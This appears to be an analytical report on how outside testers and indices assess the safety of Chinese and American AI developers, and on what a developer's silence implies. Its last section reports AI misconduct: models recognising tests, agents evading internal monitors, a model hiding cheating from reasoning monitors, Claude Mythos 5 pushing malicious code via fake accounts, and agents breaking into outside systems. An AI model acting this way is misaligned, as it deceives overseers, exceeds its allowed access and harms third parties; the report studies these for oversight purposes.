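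These findings also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that models consistently failed hacking challenges that required long-term planning. Five months later, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack, though only once in ten attempts.

Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, has a platform that tracks models over time and can detect such changes. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The report covers 15 developers and the risks of cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm and loss of control. Concordia scores each model on both capability and safety, because a capable model with poor safeguards is more dangerous than a weak one. Its index of the highest risk so far rose over the year in all four areas, by between 17% for chemical risks and 50%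 for loss of control.

Risk stayed low for the GPT and Claude families. Cyber, biological and chemical risk rose and then fell for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, as did loss-of-control risk for xAI's Grok. On a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only the Claude and GPT families always scored above 80 out of 100. Safeguards against biological misuse were generally poor. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

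### What outside tests cannot supply

Tests done after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after the model's release, and CAISI published its results for DeepSeek's R1 about eight months after that model came out. SecureBio, by contrast, tested GPT-6.2 Astra while OpenAI could still change it.

An outsider also cannot see how the developer made the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking well but could not say why. Zhipu may have trained it specifically to resist, in which case the next version probably will too, or the model may have learned to do so from the data by chance. The weights don't show whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data either.

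Outsiders cannot test models that a company uses only internally. ByteDance, for example, could have a more capable system writing its code, and no outsider could find out what that system has access to. Testers can send questions to public closed models, as Liu and colleagues did with Qwen3-max and Doubao, but they cannot turn off the filters or keep a copy. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter.

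Some evidence exists only inside the company. Outside tests cannot show how many users tried to get help with a cyberattack last month or how often an agent went wrong in real use. When an outside test finds a serious flaw, it also cannot show whether the developer already knew about the flaw and released the model anyway, which a regulator would need to know to distinguish carelessness from recklessness.

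Even when outsiders can test a model, they may not be able to trust a good result. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes June 2026 findings by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research that some Chinese models can now recognise when they are being tested.

Biological risk is hard to assess for a different reason. The published outside results on Chinese models come mainly from question sets and refusal rates, which are much cheaper than expert studies like Anthropic's. Open weights don't prevent a proper expert study, and a government could pay for one. Until somebody does, assessors will know that several Chinese models answer dangerous biology questions, but not how much the answers help.

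### The testers' own interests

America's AI Action Plan, a policy of President Trump, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in them. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. An agency with these instructions will naturally look hardest at Chinese models, especially those that worry Washington most. In the four assessments that name their American reference models, those models all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. None come from Meta or xAI, which publish much less about safety than Anthropic does.

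Politics may also affect when results appear. Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. He says the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. Remler wants more American tests and restrictions on Chinese AI, so he has a reason to complain about delay, but he was in government at the time. If he is right, governments can withhold safety results as companies do, leaving outsiders unaware of what is missing.

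None of this makes CAISI's measurements wrong, and they are less of a problem than its selection of models. CAISI has published findings that do not suit its political leadership, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and V4 Pro's lower cost than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat many of the tests.

No test is likely to settle the matter in Washington, however. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report concluding that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is possible, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But a critic could use the same reasoning to dismiss any good result for a Chinese model.

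The Chinese testers also have ties to government and industry. People from the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the industry alliance helped write CAICT's report on AI governance. Concordia AI calls itself independent, but five of its staff and three from Zhipu wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also jointly developed the risk framework behind the laboratory's tests, so the two are not fully separate sources. Such cooperation may persuade a company to test more, but it also gives Concordia something to lose if it publishes a harsh result about Zhipu.

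British testing could offer a check on both sides, but it has only just begun to cover Chinese models. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from UK AISI, according to Just Security, and the institute conducted that assessment with CAISI.

### How much of the gap the tests close

Together, CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have tested models from seven of the nine Chinese developers in the SemiAnalysis count, all except Baidu and StepFun. These tests provide much more information than the companies themselves publish, and each result narrows the range of possible averages for developers that publish little. Assessors can now say with some confidence how capable the leading Chinese open-weight models are at cyberattacks. Evidence on jailbreaks and hijacking is good for DeepSeek's 2025 models and GLM-5.2, but patchier for the rest. There is little evidence on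 biological weapons and almost none on internal systems or real-world misuse.

The tests suggest that models from developers that publish little have weaker safeguards than those from the two companies that publish most. CAISI found this for DeepSeek in 2025 and, less starkly, for GLM-5.2 in 2026. The GPT and Claude families also did better than all the others in Concordia AI's jailbreak tests. Concordia is a Chinese organisation with no obvious reason to favour American companies, so its agreement with CAISI is stronger evidence than another American test would be.

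It is less clear that publishing little itself goes with weak safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic differ from DeepSeek in money, staff and experience as well as in openness. Google also publishes at length, yet its models did not consistently score above 80 on Concordia's jailbreak test. Open weights do not seem to explain weak safeguards either, because Concordia found open-weight and closed models about equally safe overall, with open-weight models notably lower only on biology. Nobody has compared developers of similar size in the same country that differ in how much they publish, which would be a fairer test. Zhipu, the most forthcoming of the Chinese developers, did make the open-weight model that best resisted hijacking, but that is a single example.

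CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but succeeded far more often against some than others.

Weak safeguards also matter less in a model that cannot do much harm. Kimi K3 did not refuse to write exploits, but it never produced one of the most serious kind. The leading American models produced such exploits on about half the tasks when testers turned their filters off. In mid-2026, Kimi K3 was therefore easier to misuse, but the American models were more dangerous in cyberattacks if their safeguards failed. If Chinese models keep improving at this rate without better safeguards, they will come closer to the American models in the harm they can do and will still be easier to misuse.

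## How assessors interpret a developer's silence

Outside tests leave many gaps, so anyone who compares AI developers has to decide what a missing result means. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, mostly by studying sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Their models show when silence is a bad sign and when it means little.

### Why a seller might disclose everything

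Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may be vague but cannot lie. If the label is blank, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the true number.

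Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can report or conceal each fact about a product. Buyers adopt "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact he withholds is very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Kevin Smith of Stanford explains it with students' grades in teaching slides (*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*). Suppose grades range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, which gives students between 2.45 and 2.9 a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst student.

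A missing system card does not show that a company has the most dangerous model on the market. Grossman's argument for assuming the worst about silent sellers requires that buyers can check a seller's statement at no cost, as they can by counting apples. Outsiders cannot easily check a claim that virologists found a model unhelpful. The argument also requires buyers to pay less when a seller is silent, and there is little sign of that for open-weight models, whose download counts are almost unrelated to how much their model cards contain. Not all buyers agree on what counts as bad news either, since a high score for hacking may worry a regulator but attract a security company.

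### Costs and missing evidence

Disclosure also has costs, such as staff time and bad press. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost to the model. A company then publishes only if its result beats what outsiders would otherwise assume by more than the cost. In Smith's version, the lowest result worth publishing, *T*, satisfies

*T* − *c* = the average result of companies below *T*

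where *c* is the cost. Suppose companies' safety ranges evenly from 0 to 100. The average below *T* is then half of *T*, so *T* is twice the cost. If publishing costs a company as much as looking 10 points less safe, companies below 20 stay silent, and they average 10. At a cost of 30, companies below 60 stay silent and average 30. At 50 or more nobody publishes, and a silent company is simply an average one.

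Poor measurement has a similar effect. Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) describes Verrecchia's later result that companies withhold more when their information is less precise, because withholding it then harms them less. Dangerous-capability evaluations are often imprecise, as the disagreement among Anthropic's chemists showed.

A company may also be silent because it has nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect future earnings. One explanation is that some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so outsiders cannot tell them apart from managers who are withholding bad news. On the same scale from 0 to 100, if half of companies have no result, those with results below about 41 stay silent, and outsiders rate every silent company at about 41. If only a tenth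 have no result, the cutoff and the rating both fall to about 24.

Smith thinks the cost model fits better when a company clearly has the information, and Dye's model when outsiders cannot tell whether it does. By that rule, cost is the more likely reason for silence about energy use, because a company must know how much it uses. Dye's model suits a start-up that has published no biology tests, because it may never have run any.

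### How likely a silent firm's model is to be unsafe

Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 models are unsafe, that tests always give the right answer, and that firms publish only good results. The invented figures below cover cases that differ in how many firms test and how many of their good results they publish.

| | Half test, all good results published | 90% test, all good results published | Half test, 4% of good results published |
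|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Good results published | 30 | 54 | 1.2 |
| Models with no published result | 70 | 46 | 98.8 |
| Unsafe models among them | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Chance that a silent firm's model is unsafe | 57% | 87% | about 40% |

When half of the firms test, an assessor who sees no result should raise the estimated chance of an unsafe model from 40% to 57%. When 90% test, few firms are silent because they didn't test, and the chance is 87%. If every firm tested and published its good results, the chance would be 100%, as Grossman concluded. But when firms rarely publish even good results, an assessor learns almost nothing from silence.

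The calculation reduces to one line. Let *u* be the share of all models that are unsafe and *s* the share with a published good result. All the unsafe models are among the silent ones, so

chance that a silent firm's model is unsafe = *u* / (1 − *s*)

An assessor can therefore interpret a developer's silence without knowing how many firms test in secret. It is enough to know how common published good results are, which anyone can count, and roughly how many models are unsafe, which is much harder to estimate.

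The example assumes that firms that test have the same share of unsafe models as firms that don't. If careless firms are less likely to test, silence is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than the table suggests.

### Silence from Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 3.6% of Chinese releases. Even if all of those results were good, an assessor who put the chance of a bad result at 40% would raise it only to 41.5% when a developer published nothing. The effect could be larger for major models. If about 27% of releases have a result once minor variants are left out, and all of those results are good, the estimate would rise to 55%.

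For dangerous capabilities, the estimate barely changes on either count. Only three releases came with tests of cyber or biological capabilities at launch, so the estimate is 41% even after the minor variants are removed. An assessor who marks down a particular Chinese model because its developer published no biology tests is therefore inferring far too much from the omission.

Chinese developers also publish some bad results, as DeepSeek did in its *Nature* paper. Smith notes that managers in other industries also disclose bad news more often than models of disclosure predict, perhaps to build a reputation for frankness or to avoid lawsuits. The more often companies publish bad results, the less an assessor should infer from a missing result.

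Outside tests have mostly found weaker safeguards in Chinese models than in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. These results give assessors good reason to rate the Chinese safeguards lower, and would do so even if the Chinese developers had published more.

Anthropic has promised to test its models for biological weapons risks and regularly publishes the results. If its next system card had no biology chapter, readers could be nearly sure that Anthropic had results and had chosen to withhold them. It is fair to judge Anthropic more harshly than DeepSeek for the same omission, because a break with a company's own habits is much better evidence than a gap that nearly all its competitors share.

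Unannounced policy edits are easier to detect than missing tests. The Midas Project, a non-profit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, whether or not the companies announce them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a paper on such changes to safety frameworks, distinguishes uneven silence from directional silence. People who write a change log can leave uneven gaps because they record the changes they had in mind and overlook others. Inattention would not explain gaps that lean in one direction, for example if a company announced its stricter rules but not its looser ones. When an outside laboratory later fills in missing test results, an assessor can check whether those gaps also lean in one direction.

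### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to grade companies on safety, including those that publish little. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition, the index's fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and then averaged the six domain scores. The table shows the overall results and three of the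 domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered survey | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | yes | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | yes | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | yes | D+ | C− | D− |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D− | 0.88 | yes | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | no | F | D− | C− |
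| xAI | F | 0.65 | no | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | no | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | no | F | F | F |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.)

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, though Zhipu beat Alibaba by only 0.01. Answering helped in some ways, since it is itself one of the indicators and it let Meta and Google supply details of their whistleblowing arrangements that the institute could not have found in public. But as with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the ranking does not show that answering raised the companies' grades. xAI had answered every earlier survey but not this one.

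The main problem with grading on public evidence, which the institute acknowledges, is that companies control what they disclose. This makes it hard to distinguish between "poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

The grading scale makes the confusion worse because an F in Risk Assessment combines two claims: "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." Reviewers had evidence only for the first. The entries on biological and cyber testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are marked only "Not Mentioned", which justifies the finding that the companies published no credible assessment but does not show that serious harm is uncontrolled.

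The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret silence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of those companies retaliating against whistleblowers. Zhipu got an F in that domain, while Alibaba got a D− even though the institute cites a documented case of retaliation there. The grades may be defensible because the domain covers more than whistleblowing, but the absence of reports against Zhipu evidently did not count for much.

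#### The briefing on Chinese regulation

The institute attached a briefing on Chinese regulation, reused from an earlier edition, to help reviewers who know little about China. The briefing explains which rules bind companies and which only signal what regulators want. It suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their regulators expect different things of them.

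The briefing could make reviewers more or less lenient. They learn that Chinese companies already answer to a regulator, mostly about content, and so may have less reason to publish, but also that no binding national rule covers frontier risks. A standard from Shanghai lists self-replication and help with biological weapons among the capabilities of concern, but it was only a draft. The briefing offers no support for the hope that Chinese companies have privately sent the government thorough biology tests.

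On one indicator, the institute used Chinese law to fill in missing evidence. It credited DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba with watermarking their output because a national standard requires labels on AI-generated content and the government enforces it. This inference is sensible because anyone can check whether the labels are there, but the same approach would not work for dangerous-capability evaluations.

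### Documents and benchmark results

The six domains depend to different degrees on what companies publish. Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks are based almost entirely on companies' own documents and survey answers. Information Sharing measures disclosure directly but also covers a few other things, such as whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The domains on governance and existential safety also rely heavily on what companies say about themselves.

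Current Harms is the main exception. Four of its nine indicators are benchmark collections, on which a company can score well without publishing anything:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, tests resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and responses to harmful requests.
- AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests that break laws or company policies.
- TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy, fairness and other aspects of trustworthiness.
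- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard includes tests of hijacking, lying under pressure and hazardous virology questions.

Higher is better on the first three, and lower is better on the CAIS dashboard. The last column averages each company's rank on the four. Meta is missing because none of the four had results for its flagship model.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS | Average rank |
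|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | 2.9 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | 5.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | 6.3 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | 8.0 |

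Anthropic and OpenAI lead on both documents and benchmarks, and Mistral is last or tied for last on both. The companies in between rank differently on the two measures. Google shares the top grade for Risk Assessment but comes sixth of eight on the benchmarks, while Alibaba and Zhipu, which failed Risk Assessment, come third and fourth. On the hazardous virology questions, where lower scores are better, Google and Alibaba each scored 99.5 and DeepSeek scored 100, compared with 42.3 for Anthropic and 43.9 for xAI. Google's published safety documents are therefore a poor guide to how its model handles such questions.

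The benchmarks also have weaknesses. They mostly measure how a model responds to bad requests, and barely test whether it could give expert help with a weapon. A model can also do well on some of them by refusing too much. Zhipu's model had the best AIR-Bench score but by far the lowest score on the part of HELM Safety that tests the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. For some companies, the benchmark results are for a later model than the one whose documents the reviewers read. The averages are not fully reliable either, since Google's AIR-Bench average is 0.77 even though its four component scores are all above 0.80.

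Even so, the rankings differ enough to show that the Risk Assessment grades are not a good substitute for test results. The Current Harms grades don't isolate test results either, because they also cover privacy, military use and reported incidents. xAI did moderately well on the benchmarks but still got an F for Current Harms, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the institute can work out how much the benchmarks affected the final grades.

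### Counting silence as failure or leaving it blank

Giving silent companies the lowest mark encourages disclosure. If a company will get an F for publishing nothing, it may as well publish a mediocre result and get a D. The buyers in Grossman's model punish silence in the same way, and an index can do so even if real customers don't.

Recording a zero for a company that publishes nothing makes an assessment less accurate, because it treats the lowest possible score as the best estimate. Suppose five companies would score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a safety test, an average of 70. If the company with 60 publishes nothing and the assessor records a zero, the average falls to 58. Leaving that company out gives 72.5, which is much closer to the true average.

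A study of what safety frameworks contain is more accurate if it leaves out companies that haven't published one, but this lets a company avoid a low score by publishing nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored only the twelve companies that had published a framework. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba were left out because they had no framework, and Cohere would also have been left out, rather than ranked last, if it had published nothing.

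The incentive is even worse if readers assume that a missing company is about as good as the rest. In the same example, the companies scoring 50 and 60 gain by withdrawing, because readers then credit them with the average of the others, 80. The company scoring 70 now gains by withdrawing too, which raises the average to 85, and then the company scoring 80 withdraws. This process reverses Grossman's unravelling and ends with only the best company publishing and readers believing that all five score 90.

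The choice can also be hidden in a calculation. On the bias test in HELM Safety, Google's model scored 0.00, perhaps because the test accepts only answers in an exact format. Google's average of 0.87 is the mean of its other four scores, so someone apparently treated the zero as missing. Counting it would lower the average to 0.70, above only Mistral's. Leaving it out is probably right if the format caused the zero, but readers should be told about the exclusion so they don't have to recalculate the average to discover it.

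Which method is better depends on the purpose. Publishers of an index meant to change companies' behaviour have a reason to penalise silence, as long as they explain that an F can mean "no evidence". But the penalty works only on companies that care about the grade, and four of the nine did not answer the survey. A global assessment is meant to inform governments of the current situation, so it should leave missing results blank and make the blanks easy to see.

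### Reporting coverage and the reason for a gap

The easiest remedy is to state beside each finding how much of the industry it covers. According to the institute's grading sheets, five of the nine companies, all American, had published details of tests for biological or chemical risks in their flagship models. Assessors could write "five of nine leading developers, all five American, describe tests for biological risk; the other four have published no details". That is only slightly longer than "developers test for biological risk", and it lets a government official see which companies to ask about. For misuse of downloadable models, the share of downloads covered would be more informative than the number of companies.

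It is harder to tell whether a developer has not tested a model or has not published the results. The difference matters because a company that has not tested may need money or expertise, while one that is withholding results may need legal protection or pressure to publish. Assessments could use four labels: published, tested but not published, not tested, and unknown. DeepSeek's frontier-risk evaluation would be labelled "tested but not published", with a note that the evidence is an anonymous press report. Most of the other missing Chinese results would be labelled "unknown".

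Assessors can reduce the number of unknowns by asking companies only whether they ran a test, without asking for the result. Some will still refuse, and a false "yes" is hard to detect. If the law allowed it, the European Commission's AI Office could help by telling assessors which tests are in the safety reports it receives while keeping the results confidential. That would solve the problem in Dye's model, where a company with no evidence cannot credibly say so.

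### Scoring transparency apart from safety

An index could also give each company separate scores for what it publishes and for how its models behave in tests that anyone can run. Alibaba would do badly on publication and fairly well on behaviour, and Google would do the opposite. A single overall grade hides this difference, although a minister choosing a model for a public service needs the behaviour score and a campaigner pressing for openness needs the publication score.

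The Future of Life Institute already grades Information Sharing as a separate domain, but missing documents also lower a company's grades in most of the other domains, so the company is penalized several times for the same silence. Under a stricter separation, a safety score would use only test results and would stay blank where none exist, which would leave many blanks, especially for biological weapons. The score would also need to include a company's own tests, labeled as such, because they are often the only expert studies available.

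### Chinese-language sources

The institute says it used consistent search protocols for all nine companies. That is fair only if the companies publish in similar places. Chinese developers and institutes also publish in Chinese, and foreigners often learn of the results through a few translators, such as the ChinAI newsletter. An assessor who searches only in English may record a company as silent when it has published in another language.

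A Chinese search would probably turn up more on content and privacy than on pathogens, because Chinese rules and most Chinese benchmarks cover those topics. It is still worth doing, because a search that finds nothing is much stronger evidence than no search at all. Searchers should also check technical reports for results under unexpected headings. Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software. The institute noted the score but did not count it as risk assessment. The score is still evidence of how capable Chinese models are at cyberattacks, regardless of where Zhipu reported it.

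### Adapting a medical tool

Medical researchers have a structured method for this problem. When they combine many trials into one estimate, called a meta-analysis, some trials or results are missing because they were disappointing. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023), in *ROB-ME*, set out a tool for judging how much this matters. The name stands for Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence. Page and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

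1. Choose which findings to check and define which studies belong in each.
2. Identify which of those studies have no usable result, and why.
3. Consider whether whole studies are missing that nobody has found.
4. Judge the risk of bias in each finding by answering eight set questions.

In the second step, reviewers fill in a grid with a row for each study and a column for each finding. For AI, the rows could be models. The institute's grading sheets are enough to start such a grid, and the version here groups some companies to save space.

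| Developer of the flagship model | Biological and chemical tests | Cyberattack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | published | published |
| Zhipu | no details | one score, reported as a capability |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | nothing found | nothing found |

Reviewers then ask why each result is missing. The researchers may never have measured the outcome, or they may have measured it and left out a result they did not like. To find out, reviewers compare a trial's registered plan with its published report. Assessors can use an AI developer's safety framework as the plan. If the developer promises tests for biological weapons in its framework but reports none in its system card, the omission is suspicious. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu have no framework, so assessors cannot make this comparison for them. A public register where developers list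 tests before running them would fill this gap, as trial registers do in medicine.

The last step is to judge whether the missing results would noticeably change the finding. *Investigation of Risk Of Bias due to Unreported and SelecTively included results*, a plan for a study of nutrition research, lists the three verdicts from an early version of the tool: low risk, some concerns and high risk. The *International AI Safety Report* could attach such a verdict to each of its main findings. Its evidence that the best models can help novices towards a biological weapon would probably have a low risk of this kind of bias, because results from weaker models could hardly overturn it. The claim that publishing test results before release is common practice would be high risk, because the companies missing from the evidence are the ones that don't do it.

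ROB-ME would need some changes to suit AI. Page and colleagues designed it for comparisons of treatments, and for results that go missing because of what they show. Many AI results are missing because of the kind of company involved, so an adapted version should also ask whether the silent developers differ from the others in ways that affect the finding. The answers will often be a matter of judgement, and Page and colleagues recommend that at least two people answer the questions independently and then settle their differences. For findings that cover Chinese developers, at least one of them should be able to read Chinese.

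## Whether disclosure costs the companies that practise it

An AI company that publishes its safety problems could face critical reviews and headlines, government restrictions, or lawsuits, or could help its competitors. In 2026, such disclosures led to plenty of criticism. That year's harshest government measure probably had other causes, and nobody has measured how much any of this harmed the companies.

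### Critical reviews and headlines

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published at least six reviews or assessments of Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026. It could do this because Anthropic wrote long risk reports and shared unpublished material. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published METR's review alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

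The October review was similar. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

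METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising its evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes both parts of the October verdict in one heading, but the phrase "far from adequate" is much easier to quote alone.

OpenAI had a similar experience. David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to their paper, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), they had access to the company's code and documents, interviewed about a dozen of its staff, and found several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. Reuters ran the headline *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the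 fixes.

Google disclosed that, during one training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for cheating on tasks to the model's written reasoning, which safety staff read to monitor a model's behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's use of words related to cheating fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In effect, the model learned not to mention its cheating. This was a small run that did not produce any model Google sells, and the account is deep inside a very long report. The disclosure seems to have brought Google interest from researchers and little bad press.

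#### The Mythos 5 incident

The most damaging story came from a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was running without its cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

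Both organisations later published detailed analyses, which XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarises. They agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test. Arguing about this in public with a government institute is awkward for a company, but it provides evidence that an assessment of loss of control needs.

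Anthropic had meanwhile reported break-ins that it found itself. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material for METR discovered a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Preparing for outside scrutiny had therefore added an incident to Anthropic's record.

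Anthropic's explanations also drew criticism. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints from the campaigner Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misconfigured test environment. The company later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

Giving outsiders more access does not end the criticism either. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. These objections are reasonable, but a company that gives evaluators no access does not have to answer them.

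#### Scrutiny of silent developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents used inside companies, and only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. No developer that stays silent on safety appears to have faced scrutiny of this depth. Meta's participation shows that a company can give evaluators access while publishing relatively little itself.

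The bad press that silent developers get is about what their models do when someone uses them. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek made headlines, and so did the sexual images that people made with xAI's Grok. Nobody has spent three weeks inside DeepSeek or xAI looking for gaps in the monitoring of internal agents, so the public does not know how large those gaps are.

Some scandals would have reached the press without any disclosure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face did its own investigation. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action, and they would presumably have done so even if OpenAI had never published a system card. The publicity that openness caused was therefore mainly about the METR reviews, Google's training error and the incidents in Anthropic's transcripts. Mythos 5 is a mixed case, since the institute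 reported the incident but was testing a version without the usual safeguards.

### Evidence from hospitals and corporate ratings

Researchers have measured the same problem in hospitals. In *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, Bilimoria and colleagues (2013) studied blood clots after surgery at about 2,800 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that used scans least ordered 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, while the quarter that used them most ordered 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. The clot rates are adjusted for how sick the patients were.

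Hospitals with better facilities and accreditation gave preventive treatment slightly more often than other hospitals, but had higher clot rates (6.4 per 1,000, against 4.8). A patient choosing a hospital by its clot rate could easily have picked a worse one. In the same way, the hypothetical AI developer looked worse than an otherwise equal one because it monitored its models more closely.

The comparison has limits, because searching more does not always turn up more. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first search, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had started with the transcripts most likely to contain break-ins, so the wider search mostly covered less likely ones. Because Anthropic published the size of the search, assessors can distinguish four incidents in 481 million transcripts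 from four in 10,000, just as knowing the scanning rate helps them interpret a clot rate.

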